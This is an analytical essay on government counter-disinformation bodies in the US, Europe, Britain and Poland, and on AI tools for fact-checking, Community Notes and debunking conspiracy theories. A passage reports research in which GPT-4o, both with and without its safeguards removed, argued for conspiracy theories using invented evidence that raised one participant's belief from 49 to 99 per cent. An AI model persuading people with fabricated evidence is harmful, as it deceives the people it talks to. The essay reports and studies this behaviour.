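The US Department of Homeland Security announced its Disinformation Governance Board on 27 April 2022 and suspended it on 18 May. Republicans called it a "Ministry of Truth". They also attacked its director, the researcher Nina Jankowicz, for old posts they considered partisan, and she received threats. The department abolished the board in August on its advisory council's recommendation.

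Officials answered that the board had no power to remove anything and was meant to coordinate the department's existing work while protecting free speech. That appears to have been true, but the department had not published the board's charter when it announced the name, so people had to guess what the board would do. In June, two Republican senators released documents that showed officials preparing to discuss cooperation with Twitter. The documents were not evidence of censorship, but they gave people a reason to ask for details the department should already have supplied.

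Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, still calls the charge a lie. She has an obvious stake in the matter, but it is hard to fault her practical advice that a government is better off explaining too much on this subject than leaving others to supply the explanation. Allport and Postman would have predicted the result, since the announcement gave very little clear information about an important subject.

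### The Global Engagement Center

The State Department's Global Engagement Center lasted much longer. In December 2016, Congress gave it the job of countering foreign states' propaganda, and by 2024 it had about 120 staff and a budget of around $61 million. Early that year it exposed a Russian effort to spread false stories about American health programmes in Africa.

The Center's troubles came largely from a $100,000 grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organization that rates news sites for advertisers. In 2022 the Index published a list of the ten American outlets it considered riskiest, most of them conservative. Two of these, *The Daily Wire* and *The Federalist*, joined the state of Texas in suing the State Department in 2023. Elon Musk had already called the Center the worst offender in government censorship.

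The Center replied that its grant had paid for work on media abroad, not for the American list. The money still supported an organization that was steering advertisers away from American newspapers, and their owners could reasonably object. But the grant was a tiny part of the Center's budget, and a rule on grants could have addressed the objection. The Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* on standing, so accusations of this kind went to Congress without a general ruling from the courts.

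Congress let the Center's legal authority expire on 23 December 2024. The State Department moved some of the staff to a smaller office for countering foreign information manipulation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, closed that office on 16 April 2025, saying that the Center had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans.

### Comparing the designs

A narrow mandate helps, but it was not enough to protect the Center, which had one on paper. The table compares the Center with four other designs.

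| Body | Mandate | What outsiders can see | Who checks it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRD | Soviet propaganda, then almost any threat to British interests, including at home | Nothing until 1978 | Ministers and officials | Secret Vote |
| Global Engagement Center | Foreign propaganda | Published reports; grants were harder to follow | Congress and an inspector general | Public budget, with authority that expired |
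| Viginum, France | Foreign operations that use coordinated deception | Technical reports | An ethics committee chaired by a member of the top administrative court | The prime minister's defence secretariat |
| Psychological Defence Agency, Sweden | Foreign influence directed at Sweden | Reports, guidance, and documents that secrecy law does not protect | The government, auditors and parliamentary ombudsmen | State budget |
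| Independent fact-checkers | Claims by anyone, including the government | Each verdict and its sources | Readers, and peers who assess them against a common code | Donations, grants and technology companies |

Sweden's psychological defence agency opened on 1 January 2022. An earlier board had closed at the end of 2008, when few Swedes expected a war. The new agency studies deceptive campaigns by foreign powers, trains officials and journalists, and warns the public. Ministers set its budget and general instructions, but the constitution forbids them to tell an agency how to decide an individual case. This rule would make it harder for a minister to have a rival's speech declared foreign propaganda.

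The agency faced a test within weeks, when videos and posts, many in Arabic, claimed that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency called this disinformation and pointed to an Islamist website that had helped spread it. But some of the parents in the videos had lost custody of their children and believed the decision was wrong. The agency could explain that no kidnapping policy existed, but only the social services and courts could answer those parents.

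There is little public evidence on whether the agency's warnings change what Swedes believe. But the right-wing coalition that took office in October 2022 kept the agency, which the previous government had created. None of the American bodies kept both parties' support for long.

Foreign and domestic work are hard to separate in practice, because citizens repeat foreign stories and foreign operators copy domestic ones. Viginum investigates foreign accounts and not the citizens who believed them, which is a workable rule. The rule should also apply to grants and contractors, where the Center failed to keep foreign and domestic work separate.

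Fact-checkers outside government can judge claims by ministers and their opponents, which these agencies should not do, but they need someone to fund them. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, which had paid news organizations for checks, and the US government froze the foreign aid that many small newsrooms abroad depended on. Full Fact, a British charity, said later that year that it had lost its funding from Google, which had been worth more than £1 million the year before.

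Government money could fill such a gap, but it would make even honest fact-checkers look like the IRD's old press contacts. The problem would be smaller with a fund that has several donors, names them all, gives them no say over what to check, and makes multi-year grants. Such a fund would not help much if all the donors lost interest at once.

### Britain's new centre

The National Centre for Information Defence has a target but no published rules. In the speech announcing it, Andy Burnham accused Russia of forging the branding of 28 British organizations. Martin reports that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, is leading the preparations. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told him that a unit within the Cabinet Office would be very different from an agency that answers to Parliament. She hoped the centre would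 grow into such an agency.

She also noticed that "disrupt" goes further than anything Viginum does. British authorities can already impose sanctions, seize web domains and prosecute foreign interference, although prosecutors have found it hard to prove that a foreign state was behind an act. They have also used cyber attacks against Islamic State's propaganda networks. These powers belong to several bodies, and Burnham did not say which, if any, the centre would receive.

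Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, immediately called the centre a "Ministry of Truth", and a day after the speech spiked's *Andy Burnham's Ministry of Truth* (2026) predicted a "dystopian crusade to crush wrongthink". The centre had not yet done anything that either could cite as evidence.

Hurfurt (2026) makes a better argument in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, because it rests on what earlier units did. During the pandemic the 77th Brigade, an army unit for information warfare, monitored posts in Britain although the public had heard that its work was directed abroad. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, says the government is "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". That assurance would be more reliable in a statute, since the IRD also began with an entirely foreign enemy.

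*UK gears up for fight against Russia's disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) reports the opposite worry from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. She welcomed the centre but warned that it leaves domestic misinformation untouched. She is right that many harmful falsehoods start at home, but a security body run from the centre of government is the wrong body to deal with them. The police, health services and election officials can correct false claims about their own work, and fact-checkers can correct false political ones.

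Burnham made the centre's position harder by citing the amplification of far-right narratives as an example of Russian activity. Russian operators may well do this, but a voter on the right could easily have concluded that the centre was aimed at people like them. Jankowicz points out that Burnham would have won more trust by talking about lies that make people lose their savings or their vote.

### Poland's new centre

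Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called his country's Counter-Disinformation Center the first single national centre of its kind in Europe, according to *Rząd powołał Centrum Walki z Dezinformacją. Jesteśmy pierwsi w Europie* (Kozłowski, 2026). The French and Swedish agencies are older, but neither brings together so much of the state.

A draft order of 10 August, Prezes Rady Ministrów's *Zarządzenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie Centrum Walki z Dezinformacją* (2026), named the digital minister or a representative as chair. It listed 22 other seats for bodies including the police, the border guard, the national prosecutor and four intelligence services. The only regular report it required was an annual one to the cabinet, so ministers would be checking a body run by one of their colleagues.

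Meetings would be closed unless the chair decided otherwise, and everyone attending would need a security clearance. The government argued in its published reasons (gov.pl's *Uzasadnienie*) that open meetings would let the people behind disinformation adapt to its plans. This is a good reason to keep a current investigation private, but it doesn't explain why parliament should not receive the annual report.

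The government said it skipped public consultation partly because the order would not affect anyone outside the administration. All five tasks in the August draft were internal, such as advising officials and sharing information. The centre has since taken on public work too, including a website that will affect any newspaper whose article appears on it. The site will be called StopDezinfo, according to 24Kurier.pl's *Rządowe Centrum Walki z Dezinformacją zapowiada ofensywne działania, a nie tylko analizy* (2026), a sponsored release that gives the centre's own view.

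The mandate has also widened. In April 2025 the prime minister created a team whose title, given in Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie nr 18 Prezesa Rady Ministrów* (2025), refers to foreign interference and manipulation. The 2026 draft covered only disinformation in Poland, whoever produced it.

That matters because the centre will coordinate the monitoring of disinformation before the 2027 parliamentary elections. Its head, Paweł Olszewski, is a deputy digital minister. EU DisinfoLab notes that he has named the far-right politician Grzegorz Braun and a pro-Russian movement called Kamraty as threats to state security. Braun came fourth in the 2025 presidential election. Olszewski may be right about him, but if Braun has broken the law, prosecutors can charge him and a court can test the evidence. A minister's office that names an opponent as a security threat before an election is doing what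 Congress suspected the Office of War Information of doing.

Polish critics had raised objections before Olszewski gave them this example. Rowiński (2026), in *Walka rządu z dezinformacją wygląda jak krok do rozprawy z demokracją*, feared that the state would rule on disputes about values and stigmatize views it disliked. Gwiazdowski (2026), in *Rząd Tuska walczy z dezinformacja, strach coś napisać*, joked that the government had moved from disinformation to fighting information. These were predictions, made when the centre was only days old.

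NASK, the state research institute that takes part in the centre, sent platforms more than 65,000 reports of disinformation in the first half of 2026, compared with 46,500 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. According to Warsaw Business Journal, Gawkowski said that the authorities identified 24,000 incidents before the 2025 elections and had 16,000 accounts removed. Without a public log, outsiders cannot tell how many of these accounts were Russian bots and how many belonged to Poles who were angry.

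### When a state runs its own AI personas

Burnham promises to disrupt hostile campaigns and Olszewski promises to act "offensively". Neither promise rules out fake accounts, which are now very cheap to run. The covert pro-Western accounts that Graphika and Stanford studied already used computer-generated faces. In October 2024 *The Intercept* published a wish list from American special forces that included software for creating convincing fake people online.

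Existing law leaves a gap. EU rules on disclosing AI-made material took effect on 2 August 2026, as EU DisinfoLab records, but the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wants to avoid repeating the IRD's history could adopt rules of its own:

1. An official chatbot tells people at the start that it is an AI system and which public body runs it.
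2. No public body uses an invented person to persuade the general public, at home or abroad.
3. Investigators may use an invented identity to get inside a particular closed network, such as a terrorist recruiter's chat group, if a judge approves it first.
4. The unit keeps every message, and a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition can read them.
5. The government publishes the number of such identities each year, and the records themselves after a fixed period.

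Officials would object most to the second rule. They could argue that people in Russia or Iran take a risk when they follow a Western government's account, so a disguised speaker may be the only one they can safely hear. But a false name on the account does little to protect them, because the danger comes from being caught listening. Germans risked prison to hear the BBC German Service, which openly identified itself. A democracy can fund tools that hide the audience from the police.

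Rival states will use AI personas whether or not a government does. But the government still needs some evidence of benefit before copying them, and the known cases offer very little. Successful operations may have stayed secret, so the known cases are probably worse than average. The public has no way to check this, but a parliamentary committee with access to the files could.

The fourth rule is harder to apply to software than it was to forged letters. The IRD needed months to prepare a single forgery, which gave somebody time to object. Suppose a unit ran 300 personas, as many as Reuters found, and each posted 20 times a day. At a minute per post, one person would need 100 hours to read a single day's 6,000 posts. With AI agents, the unit therefore has to decide what its personas may say before it switches them on, and the committee has to be able to switch them off.

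## Using AI to check and answer false claims

A government can use AI to check and answer false claims without inventing people. AI can do much of a fact-checker's routine work, such as reading thousands of posts, spotting old claims that have been reworded and drafting replies. On X, it already writes most of the corrections that appear beneath posts, though volunteers must approve them first. Readers see many more corrections as a result, but approval takes hours, and the volunteers often can't agree about political falsehoods. Chatbots can also talk some people out of conspiracy theories, though they still make mistakes about when and how to vote.

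### What fifty checks a day can cover

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 false items appear each day and a bureau's staff can check 50 of them, or 5 per cent. If the items are variants of 100 claims, ten to a claim, and software groups them correctly, the same staff can check 50 claims and so cover half of the items.

Replies also need to be fast to come before most of an item's views. If half of the remaining views happen every six hours, the share still to come after t hours is 0.5^(t ÷ 6). A reply after one hour comes before about 89 per cent of the views, but a reply after 24 hours comes before only about 6 per cent.

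Even a prompt reply does nothing for people who never see it or don't believe it. The share of false beliefs that a bureau prevents is therefore roughly

coverage × timeliness × reach × effect

Reach is the share of later viewers who see the reply. Effect is the share of would-be believers among them whom it persuades.

| Method | Coverage | Timeliness | Reach | Effect | False beliefs prevented |
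|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check single items, reply next day | 5% | 6% | 30% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Group the variants, reply next day | 50% | 6% | 30% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Group the variants, reply within an hour | 50% | 89% | 30% | 20% | 2.7% |
| The same, but only on the bureau's website | 50% | 89% | 1% | 20% | 0.09% |

Grouping and speed together make the bureau more than 140 times as effective, but it still prevents less than 3 per cent of the false beliefs. If it publishes only on its own website, it loses nearly all of that gain. The example treats all claims as equally popular, so a real bureau could do better by choosing the ones with the most viewers.

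A correction does less good if it arrives after a post has spread. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts on X in 2023 and compared those that received a correction with similar posts that did not. Reposts after a correction appeared were 46.1 per cent lower than expected, but total reposts were only 11.6 per cent lower. The ratio of these figures implies that about three-quarters of the expected reposts had happened before the correction appeared.

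Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a team that first estimated a 61 per cent reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

### Finding a claim and recognizing it again

An automated system has to detect claims, group different versions of the same claim, find evidence, draft a reply, pass it to a reviewer and deliver it. The charity Full Fact has built tools for the first two stages. Its software picks out claims from news, social media and parliamentary reports, and Full Fact filters them by topic so that fact-checkers see the important ones first.

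The newsletter News Machines describes how the software flagged a newspaper's mistaken report of a prostate cancer study. Full Fact contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and approached the newspaper, which then published a correction.

Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a second tool, which compares new material with claims the charity has already checked and alerts staff to repeats. An earlier version compared the meaning of sentences and the people, organizations and numbers in them. Full Fact says this version "consistently" found claims repeated in different words. That is encouraging, but it is the developer's own description rather than an error rate.

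Matching software can miss a variant of a false claim, which then goes unanswered. It can also match the wrong claim, which is worse because the bureau then sends an irrelevant or false reply under its own name. For example, "The Darlington clock is two minutes slow" was true in 1940, but "Haw-Haw said the Darlington clock is two minutes slow" was false, even though the two sentences share most of their words. A bureau should measure both kinds of error on its own files before it lets software send replies.

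### From a draft to a published correction

X's corrections, called Community Notes, provide better figures for the later stages. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. AI systems began writing notes too in September 2025, under a plan like the one in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which lets both people and AI write notes but only people rate them.

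Miller, Baxter and colleagues built the busiest AI writer as members of the Community Notes staff, and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). It works from lists of posts that users have questioned. The table tracks the largest list over four weeks in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Users question the post | 682,889 | |
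| A model predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| The AI drafts a note | 76,787 | 65.9% |
| Automated checks pass a draft, and the AI submits it | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Volunteers rate it helpful, and X shows it | 946 | 10.5% |

Many of the posts that dropped out probably needed no correction, so the small final number is not a failure rate. The first filter saved a great deal of work, but it also removed nearly a quarter of the listed posts worth answering. The list contained 73.4 per cent of the posts on which people had written successful notes, and only 55.8 per cent were left after the filter.

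Evidence is harder to retrieve than a reader might conclude from these numbers. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that drafts notes on American election rumours. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and an election official may explain an incident on Facebook, where the bot can't read the explanation until a journalist repeats it elsewhere. Propagandists, by contrast, build websites for software to read. Governments could cheaply remove part of this disadvantage by letting software read their corrections.

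Searching doesn't help if nobody has established the facts yet. When a video seems to show a poll worker destroying ballots, somebody has to ask the people who were in the room.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X does not simply count votes for a note. Its algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced under the programme's original name, looks for notes that appeal to people who have usually disagreed in the past. It models each rating as

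rating ≈ μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, i(rater) is how generous the rater tends to be, f(rater) is the rater's viewpoint, and f(note) is the note's slant. The term i(note) is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. X shows the note if i(note) is high enough.

Suppose 140 people with one viewpoint all rate note A helpful (1), while 60 with the opposite viewpoint all rate it unhelpful (0), and 65 per cent of each group rate note B helpful. Note A would win a simple vote with 70 per cent. The algorithm attributes the split over A to the note's slant and scores it at about 0.5, halfway between the two groups. B keeps its 0.65 and ranks higher. This example ignores differences in how generously people rate and a penalty for notes with few ratings.

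This rule makes it hard for one party to publish its propaganda as a correction. To get around it, an attacker would need accounts with convincing records on both sides, which AI agents might eventually build.

The rule also blocks accurate notes when one side rejects the evidence. During the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer posted screenshots of changing vote totals on the Associated Press (AP) website as proof of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The AP, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and people and AI writers submitted notes. DiResta reports that none passed. An election office that relied on this system would often be unable to get its answer shown where it was most needed.

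Most notes fail because too few people rate them. In October 2026, 88 per cent needed more ratings, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*, a weekly newsletter from the publication Indicator.

### What the AI writers have added

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used AI to write fact-checking notes on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. But the AI received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually appeared later than the human ones and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes.

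To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. In the full set of ratings, the AI notes had an advantage among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. This advantage was clear on posts about health and conspiracy theories but small or undetectable on posts about AI-generated content, for which there may be no established source to consult.

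In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the American think tank R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and only 8.9 per cent of human ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and Bakker's results, because R Street counted all human notes, and people can write about any post, including those hardly anyone has seen. Li and Bakker's comparison is the better guide to quality because both kinds of note answered the same posts. R Street also found that raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

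AI has had a clearer effect on the number of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes shown on X rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers joined. Among posts with a successful note in June, 42 per cent had no notes from human volunteers, only from AI.

X itself writes most of the extra notes. In September 2026, six accounts that X runs wrote more than 90 per cent of the AI notes and 55 per cent of all the notes it showed, according to DiResta. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but they choose mostly from those the company's software proposes. This returns to X some of the power the programme was meant to give users. It also makes the system awkward to use for a government that is quarrelling with X's owner.

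Instagram's version of Community Notes still covers too few false posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on just 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot, unlike a note, can respond to one person's reasons for believing a claim. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which argued against the theory. The others talked to the model about an unrelated subject.

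The conversation with the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. These results surprised people who thought evidence could not change conspiracy believers' minds.

The same researchers then tried to find out which part of the conversation made it effective. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) randomly assigned 1,290 believers to different versions, including these six.

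| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI and participant hold a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was reliably weaker than the standard one. The experiment could easily have missed differences of less than 6 or 7 points, so it does not show that the other versions were as effective as the standard one. But it counts against the idea that people change their minds because the AI seems neutral or friendly.

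A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's own reasons, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimated that the single message had 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, although the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent.

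This may be the most useful result for a bureau, because staff can read one message before it goes out but can't approve each line of a live conversation. The bureau would still need to know the person's reasons. Participants wrote theirs down for a survey, but some might refuse to tell a ministry.

Average belief was still 65.9 out of 100 after the conversations in the second experiment, so the typical participant still leaned towards the theory. About 23 per cent of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. People whose friends and relatives shared the belief also changed their minds, as did people who distrusted AI, though the latter changed less than people who trusted it.

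The two-month result also contrasts with the British debating experiments, where most of the AI's effect on policy opinions faded within months. Perhaps people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration but seldom hear new ones about a decades-old assassination. They probably keep hearing new arguments about a current election rumour too, so a bureau should not count on a lasting effect.

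The government also should not expect many people who believe false claims to volunteer to talk to its chatbot. The experiments recruited people through an online survey service, and people who distrust the government will probably avoid its chatbot as they avoided its rumour lines.

Around one in eight British voters consulted chatbots during the 2024 general election, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used a search engine, and they found little sign that chatbots left people less informed.

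### The same skill in favour of a falsehood

Factual claims persuade people whether or not they are true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed then argued for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects was small enough to be chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against.

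The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, was almost as persuasive when arguing for the theories. One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprayed chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After the model supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

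Corrections also worked for the whole group, leaving people less convinced than they were at the start. But the researchers knew exactly which falsehoods each participant had heard, which a bureau seldom will, and they told participants directly that the AI had misled them.

When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to refute them hardly changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Developers can therefore give truth an advantage in the products they control, but propagandists who run their own models can leave the instruction out.

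### Wrong answers about voting

On 2 November 2026, the day before the American midterm elections, NPR reported that a nonprofit had tested seven AI services with questions that voters commonly typed into Google. In the nonprofit's report, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) writes that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the mistake could have led somebody to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

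Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the public website.

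Other tests found higher rates, but they measured different things. A study that Nix (2026) describes in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* found that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, but an incomplete answer need not be false. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 per cent of the time. It used only ten claims, all chosen because they were false and spreading, so the figure is weak evidence of how chatbots answer everyday questions.

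Chatbots do well on conspiracy theories and badly on polling dates, probably because people have been refuting the famous theories for years and models are trained on thousands of those refutations. A registration deadline, by contrast, may appear on one county web page, beside last year's deadline, and change at short notice. Breaking news is hard for the same reason. Full Fact found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

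A counter-propaganda bureau deals mostly with new and local claims, on which chatbots are least reliable. It also has more to lose from a mistake than a volunteer on X. An official election chatbot that misled 5.9 per cent of 100,000 voters would give 5,900 people bad instructions with the government's authority.

### What people still have to approve

Review by volunteers is slow. R Street found that the median wait for a verdict on an AI note was six hours. Posts also had a median age of about three hours when they reached X's largest list in June 2026. If half the remaining views occur every six hours, as in the earlier example, about 70 per cent of views would still be to come when the AI could first write a note, but only 35 per cent when the verdict arrived. These percentages are rough because they combine figures from different samples.

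A bureau with its own reviewers can answer false claims much faster. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to read a draft, about 2 per cent of the claim's remaining views happen during the delay. That rises to 60 per cent if the draft waits eight hours for a reviewer to start work. Paying for a night shift is therefore likely to save more time than buying faster software.

Staff should approve one answer to each claim and let software send it in reply to every item that closely matches the claim. At ten minutes per review, checking separate replies to 1,000 items would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. If those items repeat only 100 claims, two or three people could review the answers in a day.

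Some replies need human review even if it causes a delay, including the first answer to any new claim, any reply that accuses a named person or country, and any instruction that people will act on at once, such as where to vote or whether to evacuate. If a match between two claims is uncertain, the software should send it to a reviewer.

Accuracy is harder to ensure in live conversations. An automated fact-checker rated 4 per cent of GPT-4o's checkable claims false when the model was refuting conspiracy theories, even though it had been instructed to be truthful. At about 12 such claims per conversation, that is roughly one false claim every two conversations. Newer models may do better, but a bureau should test its own chatbot on current local questions before making it public. On voting rules, it should limit the chatbot to approved answers and give people a telephone number for questions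 those answers don't cover.

This caution leaves some voters without an answer. In the American test, 32 per cent of the Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Spanish speakers would have had to ring the election office more often, so the office would need somebody who could answer in Spanish.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. A person who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may hardly read the next one, especially during a crisis. The bureau can test for this by occasionally including a draft with a known mistake and recording whether a reviewer catches it before it goes out.
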